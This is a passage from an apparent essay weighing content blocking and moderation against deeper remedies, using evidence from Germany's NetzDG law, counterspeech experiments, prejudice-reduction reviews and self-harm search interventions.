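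These numbers look better from the charity's side, because the chatbot supplied roughly a fifth of new visitors to the help pages. They might have been higher if the helpline had been open when chatbot use peaked, at 10 pm. It closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5 pm on Fridays, and it stayed closed all weekend. When users typed their own messages instead of pressing buttons, the chatbot mishandled about half of the conversations that Scanlan and colleagues could read.

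### Germany's law and attacks on refugees

Stopping a search is a success only if it prevents harm. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, allows a more direct test, because researchers could count violent attacks. The law came into force in October 2017, and from January 2018 large platforms risked fines of up to €50 million if they didn't promptly remove hateful posts. The law didn't require a blocklist, and platforms relied heavily on user reports and human reviewers, so the results apply to moderation in general.

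Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first looked at tweets containing the German word for "refugee". Relative to other users' tweets, those by the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic after the law, and those by followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) became about 5% less toxic. The researchers could collect only tweets that had not been removed, so part of the drop comes from the removal of the worst ones. The drop is therefore a reasonable measure of the change in what readers saw, but a poor measure of the change in what people wanted to write.

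They then compared attacks on refugees in towns where many people followed the AfD's Facebook page with attacks in towns where few did. Before the law, trends in attacks were similar in both groups. Afterwards, attacks fell by 1% more for each additional standard deviation of followers per head, and the difference lasted for the two years they studied.

The pattern of attacks suggests that something about exposure online had changed. If the cause were instead fading anger about refugees, since far fewer were arriving than in 2015, attacks should also have fallen faster in towns where many people voted for the AfD. The opposite happened once the researchers adjusted for Facebook followers.

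The size of the fall, 1%, is less certain than its direction. The figure comes from a mathematical transformation that approximates a percentage change only when the counts are large, but in at least six in seven observations, the town had no attacks that quarter. The same estimate is a fall of about 7.5% relative to the average before the law. In a separate analysis, the researchers compared Germany with a combination of 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year.

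In a survey that repeatedly interviews the same Germans, social media users' views of refugees did not improve relative to those of non-users, even among AfD supporters. This result matters most for premise 6 because it suggests that the hostility behind the attacks did not decrease, even though the attacks did.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues think the law made it harder for attackers to find one another. Consistent with this, attacks by several people fell twice as much as attacks by one person. But they could determine the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Group attacks also seem to have been more common to begin with, which could produce the same gap. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) describe the law more confidently as disrupting the channels that turn hatred into violence.

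Other evidence about the law is less favourable. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* covers 1.6 million far-right posts from February 2017 to February 2018. Openly racist posts became less common after the law, but posts in coordinated far-right campaigns rose from about 90,000 a month to about 300,000. Users may have switched from slurs to slogans. The rise may also reflect events, since one of the campaigns took its name from Kandel, a town where an asylum seeker had killed a teenage girl in December 2017. The data end only two months after the fines began, so they can't show whether the rise lasted.

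### The same standard for deeper remedies

Critics of filters rarely ask how well the alternatives work. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice from 2007 to 2019. On average they reported some success, but 76% tested light interventions, such as a short exercise in imagining another person's point of view, and left the long-term effect unclear. The review also found signs that journals had published successes more readily than failures. The most careful studies of sustained programmes often found limited effects.

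Counterspeech, the practice of replying to hateful posts, has had similarly modest results. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. Replies that appealed to empathy reduced the users' new xenophobic tweets by 0.1 standard deviations over four weeks and led them to delete somewhat more of their old ones. Humorous replies and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

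NetzDG reduced toxicity by 0.33 standard deviations among the most toxic users and 0.08 among AfD followers. The counterspeech effect is also in standard deviations, but it measures the number of hateful tweets, while the NetzDG figures measure the tone of the tweets that remained, so they aren't strictly comparable. They do suggest that counterspeech isn't obviously stronger, even though it is the deeper remedy. The counterspeech study had the better experimental design because it assigned users at random, and counterspeech silenced nobody. NetzDG operated across a whole country, and researchers followed its effects for two years, compared with four weeks for counterspeech.

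Lasting results are also difficult to achieve in suicide prevention. *Prevention of suicide*, a review, describes a training programme that most family doctors on a Swedish island took part in. Suicides fell the following year but had risen again two years after the programme. The population was so small that both changes could have been due to chance. The effect of the gas change, by contrast, didn't depend on doctors remembering their training.

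Treatment for people who might view child abuse images is promising but not yet well tested, according to Umbach and colleagues. One early British programme closed because of its cost, despite early evidence that it improved participants' psychological and social risk factors. Umbach and colleagues point out that governments readily pay to imprison offenders but ask prevention services to prove how much abuse they prevented. Blocks have a practical advantage because a company can install one in weeks and run it for very little money per search, although someone has to keep the list up to date for as long as people keep searching.

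Work on causes may still reduce harm. Researchers have mostly tested brief interventions because these are easy to test, and a weak result from a ten-minute exercise is poor evidence about the effects of better schools or less poverty. Work on causes can also prevent harms that no filter can. A landlord whose racist posts are removed can still turn away Black tenants, but he won't want to if he stops being prejudiced. Blocking leaves a lot undone, but the coal gas case is enough to refute Premise 6's claim that only work on causes helps.

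### When blocking helps

In the successful cases, either the blocked terms had few innocent uses or the penalty for a mistake was small. Many word filters meet neither condition. A person who searches Google for news about an abuse case sees a warning they don't need and can carry on reading. The same list would do far more damage if it were used to close people's accounts.

Substitutes also took effort. The dark web takes some knowledge to use, and a group planning an attack has to find new members somewhere else. Blocking slurs in an open chat does little to stop a determined abuser, who can easily respell them, but it can still spare others casual insults from people who won't bother to.

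A block can also direct people to help, which answers part of boyd's complaint that hiding distress leaves it untreated. The evidence for this is thinner, since people clicked on an offer of help in only 0.73% of the sessions in Google's main sample. But that was still about 5,000 sessions, and the link is easy to add and silences nobody. Umbach and colleagues note that people searching about suicide click on such offers more often.

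Searches about self-harm also differ because the person searching is usually the one in danger, and may be looking for a reason not to go through with it. An empty page could cut them off from the people boyd wants them to find. For most such searches, it is probably better to put the offer of help at the top, leave supportive results in place, and block only material that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it. A word list can trigger the offer, but it can't distinguish supportive pages from harmful ones.
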